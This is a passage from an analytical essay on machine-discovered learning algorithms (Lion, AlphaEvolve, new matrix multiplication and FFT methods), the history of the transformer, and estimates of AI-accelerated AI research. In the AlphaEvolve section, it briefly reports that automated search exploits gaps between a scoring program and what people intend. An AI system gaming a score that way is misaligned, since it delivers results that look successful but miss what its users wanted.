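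Each search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs. A quick analysis could detect that about nine in ten were equivalent to earlier ones, so only 20,000 to 30,000 needed testing. Each test trained a small model for up to 20 minutes on one chip, and all the searches together took about 3,000 chip-days. By the end of a search, about 70 percent of a typical program's statements had no effect. Chen and colleagues allowed such statements because each mutation alters only one statement, so a larger improvement may require intermediate mutations that don't change what the program does, like the neutral changes in the search for cellular automata.

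People finished the job by hand. They deleted steps that made no difference and noticed that three of the remaining lines amounted to taking the sign of a number. The final rule blends the current gradient with a running average of earlier ones, keeps only the sign of the result, and moves every weight by the same amount in that direction. (As in AdamW, the weights also shrink slightly at each step.)

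Lion uses less memory than AdamW. On one large collection of images, it reached the same accuracy with as little as a fifth of the computation. When Chen and colleagues trained language models with up to 7.5 billion weights, using Lion didn't change how well the models predicted text, but their average scores on other tasks were slightly higher. *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) rates Lion as better than or comparable to the Adam family on several large tasks.

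The search was feasible because Lion is a small edit to AdamW. Researchers had also already tried signSGD, another optimizer based on signs, which updates its running average differently. Chen and colleagues therefore knew of designs close to the one they found, and the failure of their random search gives an idea of how much that knowledge helped.

### Learning rules that nobody wrote

Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding it, for example with points in a game. In 2020, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues) described it as an open question whether machines could find alternatives to the field's basic concepts, such as estimates of future reward. In 2025, *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues), published in Nature, reported that a machine had found a reinforcement learning rule that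 beat those designed by people.

In this project the rule was a neural network that processed an agent's recent experience and determined how the agent's behavior and predictions should change. Many agents learned with the same rule in different games, and gradient descent adjusted the rule to increase their reward. The search improved one rule gradually, so there is no list of candidates to count.

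*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports that the version of the rule trained on 57 Atari games scored 13.86 on them, where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1. This was better than any earlier rule. It also worked in environments it had not been trained on, including the complicated dungeon game NetHack. A second version, trained on a wider variety of environments, did better still. The rule made agents predict things its designers had not specified, such as upcoming large rewards and how undecided the agent would soon be.

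This result weakens Byrnes's argument that an outer search yields too little information to design a learning algorithm. His figure of 10 bits a month assumed that the search tests a thousand complete algorithms and keeps the best. Gradient descent can calculate how to improve every weight in the rule at once, after an agent has learned for only a short time. The rule is also a network of numbers, unlike the 13-byte rule that he and Gwern discussed, which is a formula people can read.

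The project still partly supports Byrnes, because people designed the agent, decided it would have a policy and a set of predictions, and wrote the method that adjusted the rule. They also worked with games, which computers can run quickly and score automatically. The same approach would need much more computation if each agent were the size of a large language model.

### Evolving a network before it learns

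Evolution shaped both the brain's learning rules and the state in which it begins to learn. In the experiments by Shuvaev and colleagues, each generation inherited part of what the last one had learned, unlike in nature. Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025) removed this inheritance of learned information in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*.

The computer searched over the starting weights of a small neural network. In each generation, it trained the networks briefly by gradient descent, then scored them. It added random noise to the starting weights of the best networks to create the next generation. Selection therefore favored networks that could learn well, even if they could do nothing before training.

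In one experiment, networks had to balance a pole on a moving cart. Ordinary evolution and gradient descent both produced networks that kept the pole upright for the full 1,000 steps. After 2,000 generations of the new method, the networks kept it upright for about 5 steps before training, no better than random networks. But they tended to push the cart in the same direction as the successful networks did in the same situation, so selection had some effect.

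The second task was to learn which attributes belong to which plants and animals. After 4,000 generations of evolution, the networks again performed no better before training, but they learned the task in 148 passes through the data, compared with 1,597 for networks with random starting weights.

This elevenfold gain shows on a small scale what a better starting point might do for a brain. The gain appeared only when the networks learned, so a biologist who examined them only as newborns would have missed it. The method is an inefficient way to train such a network, because it used thousands of generations to save about 1,450 passes. Evolution also needed a long search, but it only has to find a design once for billions of individuals to inherit it. The experiment also selected networks for the same task it later tested them on, so we can't infer that the method would find a starting point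 for learning in general.

### A language model in place of blind mutation

All these evolutionary searches changed their candidates at random. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses language models to propose the changes. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describe how it works.

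1. A person describes the problem in words and supplies a first program, which can be very simple, and a second program that scores solutions.
2. The system picks some of the better programs found so far and gives them to a language model, which writes a modified version.
3. The scoring program runs the new version and rejects it if it is incorrect.
4. The best correct versions join the collection, and the cycle starts again. To keep the collection varied, the system can let separate groups of programs evolve independently.

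The search can cover any program the model can write, and the feedback is whatever the person has chosen to measure. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists AlphaEvolve's improvements to data-center scheduling, circuit design and the code that multiplies matrices on AI chips. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method of the previous 56 years.

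If each proposal has a probability q of being useful, it takes 1/q proposals on average to get a useful one. Suppose the next improvement requires one particular edit of 30 bits. Random edits would hit it about once in a billion tries. A model that has read many similar programs might suggest it once in a thousand tries, so its knowledge would save 20 bits, or a factor of a million. These figures are illustrative, but the search for Lion gives some idea of how wasteful blind mutation is. In early trials, Chen and colleagues found that invalid programs could stop all progress unless they were filtered out, and that nine out of ten valid programs were duplicates.

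A language model's proposals take longer to produce than random edits. If the model takes two seconds to write a program, a single core running *AutoML-Zero* could have made and tested up to 20,000 in the same time. The model would then have to be thousands of times as likely to propose something useful to make the search faster. But if each test takes 20 minutes, the two seconds hardly matter, and any increase in the chance of a useful proposal shortens the search. Knowledge is therefore most valuable when tests are slow, as they are for learning algorithms. It can also narrow the search too much, since a model that has learned from existing programs is less likely to suggest one that resembles none of them.

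People contribute more than the list of steps suggests. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering constraints they had forgotten to state and revising the scoring. A search will exploit any gap between the score and what people want, and they often notice the gap only when they see the results. In such cases, people now work on specifying the test instead of finding the design themselves.

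### Algorithms that people missed for decades

Matrix multiplication is a particularly clear case of a short design that was hard to find. The ordinary method takes about n^3 multiplications for two n-by-n matrices, and eight for 2-by-2 matrices. According to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021), Volker Strassen reportedly set out in 1969 to prove that eight were necessary, failed, and then realized that seven are enough.

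Strassen's method also works when the four entries of each matrix are themselves matrices. Doubling n therefore multiplies the work by seven instead of eight, and the total grows as n^(log2(7)), or about n^2.81. The whole method is specified by 84 coefficients, each −1, 0 or 1, so it fits into 17 bytes. Anyone can check it in a few minutes with school algebra, yet people had assumed for centuries that n^3 was the best possible.

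Researchers then lowered the exponent from 2.81 to about 2.376 by 1987. Progress almost stopped after that, and by 2024 the exponent was still just above 2.37. In Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024), the computer scientist François Le Gall calls the later improvements small and extremely difficult to obtain.

In early October 2026, OpenAI published a matrix multiplication method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, which came from an unnamed internal model. For matrices with a million rows, ignoring constant factors, the improvements between 1987 and 2024 reduced the number of operations by about 6 percent, and the new method reduces the remaining number by about four fifths. Constant factors have usually made methods of this kind too slow for practical use. Within weeks, Shpilka (2026) explained the method for other researchers in *Exposition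 of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

On November 24 OpenAI followed this with a 111-page paper proving that no method can do better. The result contradicts a long-standing conjecture that the exponent is 2, meaning that a computer could multiply matrices almost as fast as it can write down their entries (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). Some of the human effort since 1969 had therefore gone into looking for a method that doesn't exist, and failed attempts could not show whether it didn't exist or was just hard to find.

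The Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into frequencies, has a similar history. Since 1965 programmers have used a method that takes about n log n operations for n measurements. *The Mathocalypse* (Scott Aaronson, October 2026) reports that OpenAI published an AI-generated method that takes very slightly fewer. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Andreas Maier, December 2026) reports that in November OpenAI proved that about n√(log n) operations are enough, and that no method that only adds numbers and multiplies them by constants can use fewer. For a million measurements, this reduces the number of operations from the 1965 method by a factor of about four and a half, again ignoring constants.

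These cases are evidence against the idea that researchers with insight quickly find whatever short designs exist. Many capable people knew exactly what they were looking for and could check a proposed answer, yet they missed these methods for decades. The cases also show that AI may succeed in searches where people have failed for decades. We can't tell from these cases how many attempts the AI needed, so we don't know how much of its success came from better proposals and how much from more of them.

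### Why learning algorithms are harder to check

A computer can determine whether a proposed matrix multiplication formula is correct. For Strassen's method, it only has to compare 64 coefficients. This check is also enough for large matrices, because the method applies the same formula at every size.

Long proofs can have exact checks too. The proof checker Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes how outsiders rebuilt the matrix multiplication proof, with 95,910 definitions and theorems, and ran it through two separate checkers. When a proof fails, the checker identifies the faulty step, much as a separate test for each block of a 40-bit string shows which block is wrong. Developers can also use exact checks to train a model on huge numbers of problems,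 since no person has to grade the answers.

There is no comparable formula for the quality of a learning algorithm. To judge an algorithm, researchers have to train a model with it, and they can test fewer candidates as the tests become more realistic.

| Search | Candidates tried | Average time per candidate |
|---|---|---|
| *AutoML-Zero*, largest runs | roughly 10^13 | less than a thousandth of a second |
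| Lion, one search | 200,000 to 300,000, of which at most 30,000 needed training | up to 20 minutes of training |
| Random cells for text networks | just over 300 | about 10 minutes |

Even the tests for Lion used small models as stand-ins. The models Chen and colleagues wanted an optimizer for take more than 10,000 times as much computation to train. Running 25,000 tests on them would have taken more than 3 million chip-days, compared with 300 for the actual search.

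Small stand-in tasks can also favor the wrong design. In half of 50 runs, the programs' performance on larger tasks began to fall early on, while their scores on the small tasks kept rising. Chen and colleagues dealt with this by testing promising programs on tasks ten times larger, and the survivors on tasks a hundred times larger. Similarly, some of the programs evolved by Real and colleagues set the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights, equal to the length of a certain vector. That length happened to be a good value on small images but not on large ones, so people had to find the line and replace it.

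Stopping a test early causes errors as well. After 300 passes through the text, the four best cells that Li and Talwalkar compared were almost equal, with validation perplexities between 63.8 and 64.0. One cell tied for second was last by the end of training, 3,300 passes later. The same algorithm can also give different results from different random starting weights. Repeating each test reduces this error but multiplies the computation required.

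In reinforcement learning, a test may also require simulating a world in which the agent can act. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) left direct searches for readable programs out of its experiments because they take too much computation. The searches that found Lion needed up to 30,000 tests each, even with a good starting point, and testing many different programs at once on a graphics card is inefficient because each does different calculations.

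The obstacle is smaller for parts of a learning algorithm whose effects show up quickly and persist in larger models. This is partly true of optimizers, which helps explain why a search could improve on AdamW. The obstacle is much larger for a design whose advantage appears only after long training. For example, a method that lets a system keep learning for years might look no better than other methods in a 20-minute test.

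## How much trial and error has AI research needed?

Most of today's language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that eight researchers at Google introduced in 2017. The design is short enough that nanoGPT defines it in about 300 lines of code and trains it with about 300 more. But Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had described the first artificial neurons in 1943, 74 years before the transformer. Researchers spent part of that time searching for ideas and part of it waiting for computers fast enough to use them.

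### From the perceptron to the transformer

In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, a single layer of artificial neurons that adjusts its weights whenever it makes a mistake. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a single layer can't represent even a parity function of two inputs. Two layers can, but researchers had no efficient way to train them. In 1970 Seppo Linnainmaa published the backward calculation needed for such training, but as a way to track rounding errors. The method became popular for neural networks only in 1986, through a paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams.

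Researchers long processed text with recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and keep a summary of the earlier words. The most successful kind was the LSTM (long short-term memory) of 1997. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention, which lets a translation network use every word of the original sentence and give more weight to the relevant ones. The transformer keeps attention but drops the word-by-word reading, so a computer can train it on all the words of a passage at once, which suits graphics cards much better.

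Its other main ingredients were not new either.

| Ingredient of the 2017 transformer | Published |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1970, popular from 1986 |
| Learned lists of numbers that represent words | 2003 |
| Attention | 2014 |
| Adam, the optimizer that AdamW later modified | 2014 |
| Residual connections, which let a signal bypass a layer | 2015 |
| Layer normalization, which keeps signals at a steady strength | 2016 |

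Four of the six were at most three years old. Much of the wait therefore resembles a chain of dependent changes in evolution.

Nobody has counted the attempts AI research has taken. The conference now called NeurIPS, one of the field's largest, published about 7,000 papers between 1987 and 2017, but many were not about neural networks, and other conferences published neural network research too. Papers also leave out most failures. The transformer paper lists results for about 20 versions of the model, but a footnote credits co-author Niki Parmar with evaluating "countless model variants".

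If people had tried a million designs in all, choosing them at random would have given about 20 bits of optimization. In *AutoML-Zero*, finding a program for even a trivial task took up to 40 bits. The two search spaces differ, but the gap suggests that researchers chose what to try far better than at random. The list of ingredients also shows how much they built on partial successes.

### Waiting for hardware

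Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, added up the computation used to train every model for the paper that introduced the transformer. The total was about 4 × 10^19 operations, run on a single machine with eight graphics cards. The smaller of the paper's two main models took 3.3 × 10^18. Dividing these figures by the speed of older machines gives the time those machines would have needed, and so a rough idea of when hardware stopped being the obstacle.

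| Machine | Smaller model | All experiments in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Cray X-MP supercomputer, 1986 | 100 years | 1,300 years |
| ASCI Red, the fastest computer of 1997 | 5 weeks | 14 months |
| Two gaming cards, 2012 | 12 days | 5 months |
| Eight graphics cards, 2017 | half a day | 5 days |

These times assume that a program could have kept every machine equally busy, which makes the older ones look faster than they would have been. Even so, nobody could have trained the transformer in 1986, and almost nobody could have in 1997. By 2012 a student could have trained the smaller model in a few weeks, on the same two graphics cards that Alex Krizhevsky used for AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the boom in deep learning. So a lack of ideas was the main obstacle for only about the last five years before the transformer appeared.

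The two kinds of waiting are hard to separate completely, because researchers also use computers to find ideas. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that more computing power lets researchers run more experiments to test their ideas. Weak hardware can also hide the value of a good design. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small LSTMs and small modern transformers on the same text. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. A researcher with the computers of 1997 would have seen a smaller advantage from the transformer than one with the computers of 2017, and might have abandoned it.

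### Changes that did not help

Since 2017, researchers have proposed many modifications to the transformer, usually with experiments in which the modification helped. Narang, Chung and colleagues rebuilt more than 40 of them in one program for *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). They trained each version on the same text with the same settings, and kept either its number of weights or its number of operations close to the original's. The original had 223 million weights. They then tested the versions on language understanding, summarization, question answering and translation.

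Most of the modifications did not meaningfully improve the results. Of those that did, some were minor changes, some added weights or slowed the model, and several had been developed in the same program that Narang and colleagues used for the tests. This last group suggests that an improvement can depend on details of a program that nobody has noticed or written down. To rule out their own mistakes, Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new versions. Six replied, and all confirmed that the code was correct. The Evolved Transformer, one of the designs that did poorly, had come from an automated evolutionary search.

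The test put new designs at a disadvantage, since they may need different settings from the old one. But it was realistic in one respect, because developers want a new idea to work without months of adjustment.

A repetition with newer ideas and larger models gave much the same result. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared 19 modifications with an unmodified model (the paper's count of 20 includes the unmodified one). They trained models with 1.2 billion weights and scored them on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. To measure how much scores vary by chance, they trained the unmodified model three times from different random starting weights.

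| Result at 1.2 billion weights | Modifications |
|---|---|
| Better, after allowing for the number of comparisons | 2 |
| Possibly better | 4 |
| No detectable difference | 7 |
| Possibly worse | 1 |
| Worse, after allowing for the number of comparisons | 5 |

One of the two clear improvements failed at 3 billion weights, where training broke down in all three attempts. The other, Softpick, is a one-line change that lets the model give some words exactly zero attention. It raised the average score from 48.3 to 49.2 percent. That gain could be luck, because the difference between three runs with Softpick and three without would arise by chance about once in 190 times, and testing 19 modifications would produce at least one such result by chance about a tenth of the time.

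Zhao and colleagues also found that the quickest measure of a design can be misleading. Researchers often judge a design by how well it predicts text, because training already produces that figure. By this measure one modification, Sigmoid Attention, was only 2.4 percent worse than the original, but its average test score was 16 percentage points lower. The modifications that had looked promising at 1.2 billion weights also ranked quite differently at 3 billion. Each smaller run took about 16 hours on eight chips, and each larger one took three days on 16 chips.

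Even when a change works, its inventor may not know why. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, altered the part of each layer that processes words separately. The original multiplies a word's list of numbers by a matrix, sets negative results to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. Shazeer's variants calculate two lists from the same word and multiply them entry by entry before applying the final matrix. They scored slightly better, but he offered no explanation and attributed their success to divine benevolence.

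Shazeer's variants passed Narang and colleagues' test, which most other modifications failed. Two of the variants improved results on all the tasks without slowing the model down, and one of these, SwiGLU, is now part of the standard design. Six years after Shazeer proposed the variants, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the reasons they work as poorly understood.

### Where analysis pointed to the answer

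Other ideas came from working out what was wrong with an existing design. In 1991, Sepp Hochreiter analyzed why recurrent networks failed to learn connections between distant words. Training sends a correction backwards through the text and multiplies it by some factor at every word. If the factor is 0.8, about 1/70,000 of the correction is left after 50 words. If the factor is above 1, the correction grows out of control. Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber therefore designed the LSTM with a path along which the factor is exactly 1. Residual connections later did something similar for networks with many layers.

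The transformer contains a smaller example. To calculate how much one word should influence another, it multiplies two lists of 64 numbers entry by entry and adds up the products. If the numbers vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the sum has a standard deviation of √64 = 8. The next step raises e to the power of each sum, so a typical difference of 8 between two sums would give one word about 3,000 times as much weight as another, and training could hardly correct it. The inventors divided the sum by 8, which reduces the ratio to about 2.7.

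Researchers don't need training experiments to show that some improvements leave a model's accuracy unchanged. Nine of the 36 innovations Barnett catalogued used a negligible number of operations, typically because they do the same mathematics more efficiently. One is ZeRO, which divides a model's stored numbers among many chips so none has to hold a full copy. Its inventors only had to measure speed and memory use, though they did so on hardware about 600 times as fast as the transformer's eight cards.

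AI research often combines analysis with experiment. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted formulas to many training runs and concluded that developers should use extra computing power mostly to train larger models rather than to train on more text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, outperformed a model four times its size trained with about as much computation. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the earlier error partly to the small size of the models in Kaplan's experiments.

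In each case researchers could state the fault precisely: corrections shrank, sums spread too widely, or chips stored the same numbers twice. A precisely stated fault leaves few repairs to try. Nobody can explain as precisely why people learn from so much less data than language models do.

### What an idea costs

The 36 innovations come from Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two open models whose developers described their methods in detail. Barnett estimated the computation used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each innovation, where the paper gave enough information. The figures are small by current standards. The AdamW experiments took about 2 × 10^19 operations, less than those for the transformer, and the experiments for FlashAttention, a faster way of computing attention, took 6 × 10^20. One of the largest training runs of 2025 used about 12 million times as much computation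 as the transformer paper's experiments. About half of the innovations could have been developed with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model.

These figures leave out failed experiments that nobody published, earlier work that an idea relied on, and later tests at full size. The unpublished failures could have used a very large amount of computation. But even if the transformer's inventors had used a thousand times as much computation as they reported, the total would still be less than a ten-thousandth of the computation in a 2025 training run. Among innovations that used more than a negligible amount of computation, the amount per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical amount will reach 10^24 operations in 2028.

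Few of the ideas that researchers find make much difference. An earlier study estimated that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms reduced the computation needed for a given level of performance 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce this figure by removing improvements from a small transformer. Most of the improvements reduced computation by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped, so the actual saving over an LSTM was 7.9-fold rather than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate effects.

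They then estimated how the gains would grow with computation. For the models of 2023, they estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold. The change from the LSTM to the transformer contributed 352-fold, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text contributed 3.7-fold. Measured in doublings, these two changes account for 88 percent of the total. Everything else they included contributed a factor of about 2.6.

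The largest transformers in these experiments had 29 million weights, so the figures for 2023 are extrapolated to models thousands of times larger. The figures also leave out improvements in training data, which are hard to measure. Still, if the pattern is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from steady discovery came from one design, whose benefit grew as developers trained it with more computing power. Researchers would then have found fewer important ideas than the factor of 22,000 suggests, among very many that made little difference.

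### Do ideas get harder to find?

In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues compared research effort with results in several fields. The number of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but by 2014 each doubling took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found that each researcher's output had also fallen in farming, medicine and the economy as a whole.

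The philosopher David Thorstad used this finding in "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024) to argue against the idea that AI systems will improve themselves at an ever faster rate. He points out that researchers take the easiest ideas first, so constant progress needs growing effort, and accelerating progress needs even more. He adds that exponentially growing computing power has brought only steady gains in some fields, such as chess.

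One reply is that AI could supply the growing effort itself. Suppose that the growth rate of a technology is

growth rate = research effort / (level of the technology)^β

where a larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. For chips, Bloom and colleagues found that effort grew by about 7 percent a year while the number of transistors grew by about 35 percent, so β is about 0.2. The researchers who design chips do not multiply when chips improve. But if research effort did grow in proportion to the technology, a tenfold improvement would raise effort tenfold and the difficulty only by 10^0.2, or 1.6. Growth would become about six times as fast. For the economy as a whole β is about 3, and by the same calculation growth would fall to a hundredth.

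So progress can accelerate even if ideas get harder to find. Whether it does depends on whether β for AI software is above or below 1, and we can't tell which from Barnett's figures. Computation per innovation may have risen because ideas are getting harder to find, or only because researchers had more computing power to use. The computation used in notable training runs grew even faster, by a factor of about 4 a year. The formula also treats research effort as a single quantity, but AI research needs both computers for experiments and people, or AI systems that do their work.

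### When AI does part of the research

The best evidence about AI's effect on the search comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks examining data inside the company and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the figures. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on an index that combines many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures between 1.1 and 2.9. The figure is 1.4 when models from other developers are included.

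METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the acceleration. But AI does not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, so people still direct the search.

Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers speed up. Readers can therefore judge the benchmark trend themselves but must trust METR on how much of it is due to AI. Benchmarks also favor tasks with clear answers, and a system could improve twice as fast on those tasks without improving twice as fast at choosing a research direction.

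A small experiment supports the view that better models make some research faster. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either an older or a newer Anthropic model. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But running time is much quicker to measure than the quality of a new design.

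Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI doubled the rate of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by far more. Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Models improve through better algorithms and more training computation. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes both work and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of the work, so the work has to be four to nine times as fast. Easy ideas then run out sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten. Anthropic employees informally report a factor of about twelve.

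Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that the computing power for experiments probably did rise. A company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has good reason to run more experiments. Tadepalli assumes that progress is proportional to work^0.55 × computing^0.45. Doubling both inputs then doubles progress, but with computing power held constant, work would have to rise 3.5-fold to have the same effect. By this calculation, AI accounts for only 55 percent of the acceleration METR attributed to it, or 44 percent of the whole acceleration, and additional experiments account for another 36 percent of the whole.

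Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of this argument, quotes an Anthropic researcher who is now short only of ideas and computing power, no longer of code. It also gives the argument's main weakness, which is that extra computing power may have been expensive, because Anthropic has to buy more chips or take them from its customers. If each additional chip is much harder to get than the last, the company will have added fewer experiments, and more of the credit belongs to AI. The disagreement is partly about how to assign credit, since AI could also be credited with the additional experiments if they were worth running only because it had supplied the ideas.

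### Can better ideas replace experiments?

A company with ten times as many capable researchers but the same computers might soon have nothing left to run its tests on. Economists describe such cases by the elasticity of substitution, a number that is below 1 if each input is of little use without the other and above 1 if more of one can make up for less of the other. A standard formula for progress P from work W and computing power C, with equal weights, is

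P = (½W^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where the elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ).

With computing power fixed, progress speeds up by the following factors.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the work | 100 times the work | Unlimited work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

If the elasticity is 0.5, even an infinite number of AI researchers could only double the rate of progress. Cotra and Tadepalli use formulas with an elasticity of 1.

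Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, the two inputs are substitutes. In a second model, which accounts for the growing size of the best AI systems, they are complements. The second model applies if only tests near full size are informative. If a company's computing power grows tenfold but its largest AI system also needs ten times as much computation, the company can run no more full-size tests than before. The data cover too few companies and years to determine which model is right.

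Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that computing power may not hold back AI research until a late stage. He reasons that more or better researchers can design experiments more carefully and choose the most promising ones, so estimates of the elasticity from other industries are probably too low for AI. The record of failed modifications gives this argument some support. If only one in 19 published ideas lasts, someone who could correctly rule out half of them in advance would need half as many tests. History also supports Davidson, because computing power for experiments has grown by many more orders of magnitude than the number of researchers since 2012. If progress had required the two in nearly fixed proportions, one of them would have been almost worthless at either the beginning or the end of that period.

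The opposing argument is strongest for ideas that show their value only in large models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme formula in which a model's capability is

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computation used for training. If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing until T rises as well. With such algorithms, automated research would soon run into a limit however good its ideas were. But there is another explanation for the pattern that Gundlach and colleagues found. Developers may have looked for algorithms that do well at large scale because they expected to have more computing power every year. If the growth stopped, they could look for algorithms that work better at the scale they already have.

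Besides computers, the difficulty of organizing many researchers could limit progress. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that someone has to divide research among workers, coordinate them and combine their results. Methods for doing this have usually kept up with the number of human researchers, but they might not keep up with a sudden, large increase in the number of AI researchers.

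Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. If Tadepalli is right, that may be because Anthropic can buy more computing power, in which case the finding doesn't show what would happen if it couldn't. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. A company could test whether acceleration depends on computing power by giving similar teams the same AI systems but different amounts of computing power for experiments, then comparing how much each team improves a model of fixed size.
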